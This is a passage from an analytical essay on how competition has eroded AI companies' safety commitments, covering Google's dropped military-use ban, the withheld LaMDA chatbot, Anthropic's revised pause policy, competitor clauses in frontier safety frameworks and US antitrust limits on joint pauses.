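Two of Google's competitors publicly disagreed with its restraint on military work. In October 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the people who defend the country should have its best technology, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon made a similar case. Both companies wanted military contracts, so they had a commercial reason to take this view, but a law forbidding such work would not have convinced them that Google's restraint was right.

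Google dropped its own ban in February 2025 by removing a list of prohibited uses from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. By then OpenAI had removed a general ban on military uses from its policies, and Anthropic was supplying its models to US defence agencies through Palantir. Google's rivals had not adopted its ban, and keeping it would have left Google out of a growing market.

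IBTimes UK lists an April 2026 classified AI deal with the Pentagon among Sofia Liguori's reasons for resigning from Google DeepMind. She also objected to Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles. But those principles no longer contain the ban that staff won in 2018, so a review could approve work that the original version would have excluded.

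### The chatbot Google wouldn't release

A company can also choose caution and lose the employees who argued against it. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas helped build LaMDA, a Google chatbot that could hold long, open-ended conversations, and wanted to make it available to the public. Google's executives refused, saying it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

These overruled staff wanted Google to take more risk, so theirs was not safety dissent. But they had the same choices as the evaluator, and they left in 2021 to found Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. Klepper and Thompson's model of spin-offs applies equally well to them, because it depends only on how far the employee's preferred strategy is from the company's. People who leave to take more risk may find it easier to raise money, though, because investors can readily see the appeal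 of a product that a large company is too nervous to launch. It is harder to persuade investors to back someone who leaves in order to launch more slowly. Anthropic's founders persuaded them, but they also planned to build leading models.

Google, too, had reasons besides safety for its refusal. Shazeer later complained that large companies thought launching anything fun was too risky for their brands. Google also earned most of its money from search advertising, which a good chatbot might undermine.

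OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's managers declared a "code red". In March 2023 Google released its own chatbot, Bard, which at first used a version of LaMDA. The New York Times reported the following month that two Google reviewers had recommended against the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their report. She told the newspaper that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had also added some risks to the report.

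Chatbots still invented facts in March 2023, so Google's original worry was still valid. But by then a rival had more than 100 million users, so Google had more to lose by waiting. This is one of the clearest cases of a company relaxing its caution because of competition.

Character.AI's later history gives some support to Google executives' decision not to release LaMDA in 2021. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots, died by suicide. Other families brought similar claims. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the cases. No court had decided whether the chatbots caused the harm. Character.AI also built its own models and designed its own product, so the claims don't show what would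 have happened if Google had released LaMDA.

In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google reportedly agreed to pay about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer and De Freitas. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Google has not made a comparable offer to Timnit Gebru or Margaret Mitchell.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

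A company that adopts a safety rule early may give it up if its rivals don't follow. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which helped start the spread of frontier safety frameworks, is the best-documented case because each version is public. The table compares what the company said about holding back.

| Date | When Anthropic would hold back | How rivals could change this |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety procedures | It could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly |
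| October 2024 | Whenever a model crossed a danger threshold and the company couldn't provide the required safeguards or an adequate temporary substitute | It might lower the safeguards if another developer was passing the threshold without equivalent ones and seriously endangering the world |
| February 2026 | Most clearly when it judged the risk of catastrophe significant and believed it had a significant lead | It could stop waiting once it no longer believed it had that lead |
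| June 2026 (a statement, not the policy) | If other leading developers verifiably slowed down or paused too | Their participation became the condition |

Suppose Anthropic has a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and needs four months to build proper safeguards. Under the 2024 policy, it would wait four months unless a reckless rival triggered the exception. Under the 2026 policy, it would also have to consider how far behind the nearest rival was. It should still wait if it had a year's lead, but the policy would no longer commit it to waiting if the lead were two weeks.

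Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It also said that governments had been slow to act, that the science of measuring dangerous abilities was less clear-cut than it had hoped, and that a single company probably couldn't meet the strictest security standards without government help. It replaced the old promise with regular public reports on risk and a published plan for improving its safeguards. It also recommended measures for the whole industry, some stricter than those it would now promise to take alone.

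The company developed the argument in a June essay on AI that designs its own successors, warning that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the public deliberation that is missing (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Felstead agrees, and cites the 2023 open letter that asked every developer to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

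Critics reply that a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping is expensive, because a company with a comfortable lead can wait without falling behind. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, when it has billions of dollars at stake. Chris Painter of METR, which helped originate the frameworks, told TIME that the change showed safety methods weren't keeping up with AI's abilities. He worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

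Anthropic's argument is strongest if a rival is close behind and less careful. But every leading developer can say this about the others, and the critics are right that the old promise was meant to keep Anthropic from acting on that reasoning. Anthropic's later decision to delay a training run by at least six weeks counts somewhat in its favour because it didn't wait for anyone else, though it was free to choose the length of the delay.

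### Clauses about competitors

Other developers had reserved similar freedom earlier. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser, saying only that whether the company adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

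Meta's definition of danger had a similar effect. Under its 2025 framework, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released a model that gave an attacker the same help, Meta's model might not reach that level.

The reasoning behind these clauses is that safeguards on one model do little to stop a criminal who can get help with a biological weapon from another. But the clauses can also lead companies to weaken their safeguards in turn. Company A launches a poorly protected model, company B weakens its safeguards because of A, and company C weakens its own because of both. Each can truthfully say that it added little to the danger, even though an attacker now has three models to try instead of one, and so a better chance of succeeding. OpenAI's conditions are a partial defence, because it would have to announce the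 change and explain it.

### When companies need to act together

US competition law may prevent companies that won't pause alone from agreeing to pause together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to stop making and selling something.

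Courts might not accept safety as an excuse even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because a catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation, and of damages of three times the plaintiffs' loss.

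He also points out that a pause would work only if companies made firm commitments, checked on each other and penalized cheating, but each of these steps would help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

Much safety cooperation carries less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information about threats from discussing release dates or the pace of development. US agencies accepted the first kind of sharing for cybersecurity in 2014. The table applies this distinction and Felstead's to the evaluator's rule, but it is only a rough guide because the details would matter in court.

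| What two companies do | Likely risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone to test its final models | Low | They have no agreement |
| They exchange test methods and reports of flaws | Low | They share no prices, plans or launch dates |
| Each lets the same auditor halt its launches | Moderate | One company's failed test could hold back the other's product |
| They agree that neither will launch until it has finished two weeks of tests | High | They are jointly limiting when products go on sale |
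| Both obey a law that requires the tests | Low | Obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Antitrust law could therefore explain why companies haven't slowed down together, but it is a poor explanation for why a company would fail to test its own models properly.

#### The September lawsuit

Four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They base much of their case on the events of 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with him. They argue that rivals can't lawfully settle "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

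The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous. According to the Associated Press, they don't object if each company decides on its own to slow down. Nor do they object if the companies ask the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They will presumably have to show that the public statements amounted to an agreement. The companies can answer that endorsing an essay isn't a contract, and that each has since paused or kept launching on its own timetable.

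By mid-November the court had reached only preliminary questions. SpaceXAI had tried to invoke arbitration and separate itself from the other defendants, but Mathur-Ashton reports that the judge refused to allow the separation (*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). That ruling doesn't indicate who will win.

#### Where the US authorities stand

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin work, and the company had already been discussing AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Fear of antitrust law evidently hadn't prevented those discussions.

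Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the largest companies would use it to keep out smaller ones. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, thought existing law left enough room for safety work. He was considering an update to the 2014 cybersecurity guidance and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. On 17 September he said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption by 7 October.

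Outside experts mostly agree with the officials about exemptions, but many want clearer guidance. That was the most common view among the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One specialist recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the request for an exemption a ruse.

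Companies have reason to complain about the lack of guidance. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum. Companies can ask for an official opinion on a particular plan, but Just Security notes that this often takes months, and an AI model can be out of date by then.

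As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have issued new guidance on AI safety agreements, and Congress hasn't passed an exemption. The signatories of the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, but the terms listed in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) include neither an antitrust waiver nor a limit on the speed of development. The Justice Department announced a task force on advanced AI in November. The companies wanted reassurance, but the task force's duties include guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

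Even favorable guidance from the federal agencies would only partly protect companies. It would indicate when the agencies were unlikely to act, but judges wouldn't have to follow it, and customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when a model reaches a specified danger level, though he thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon.
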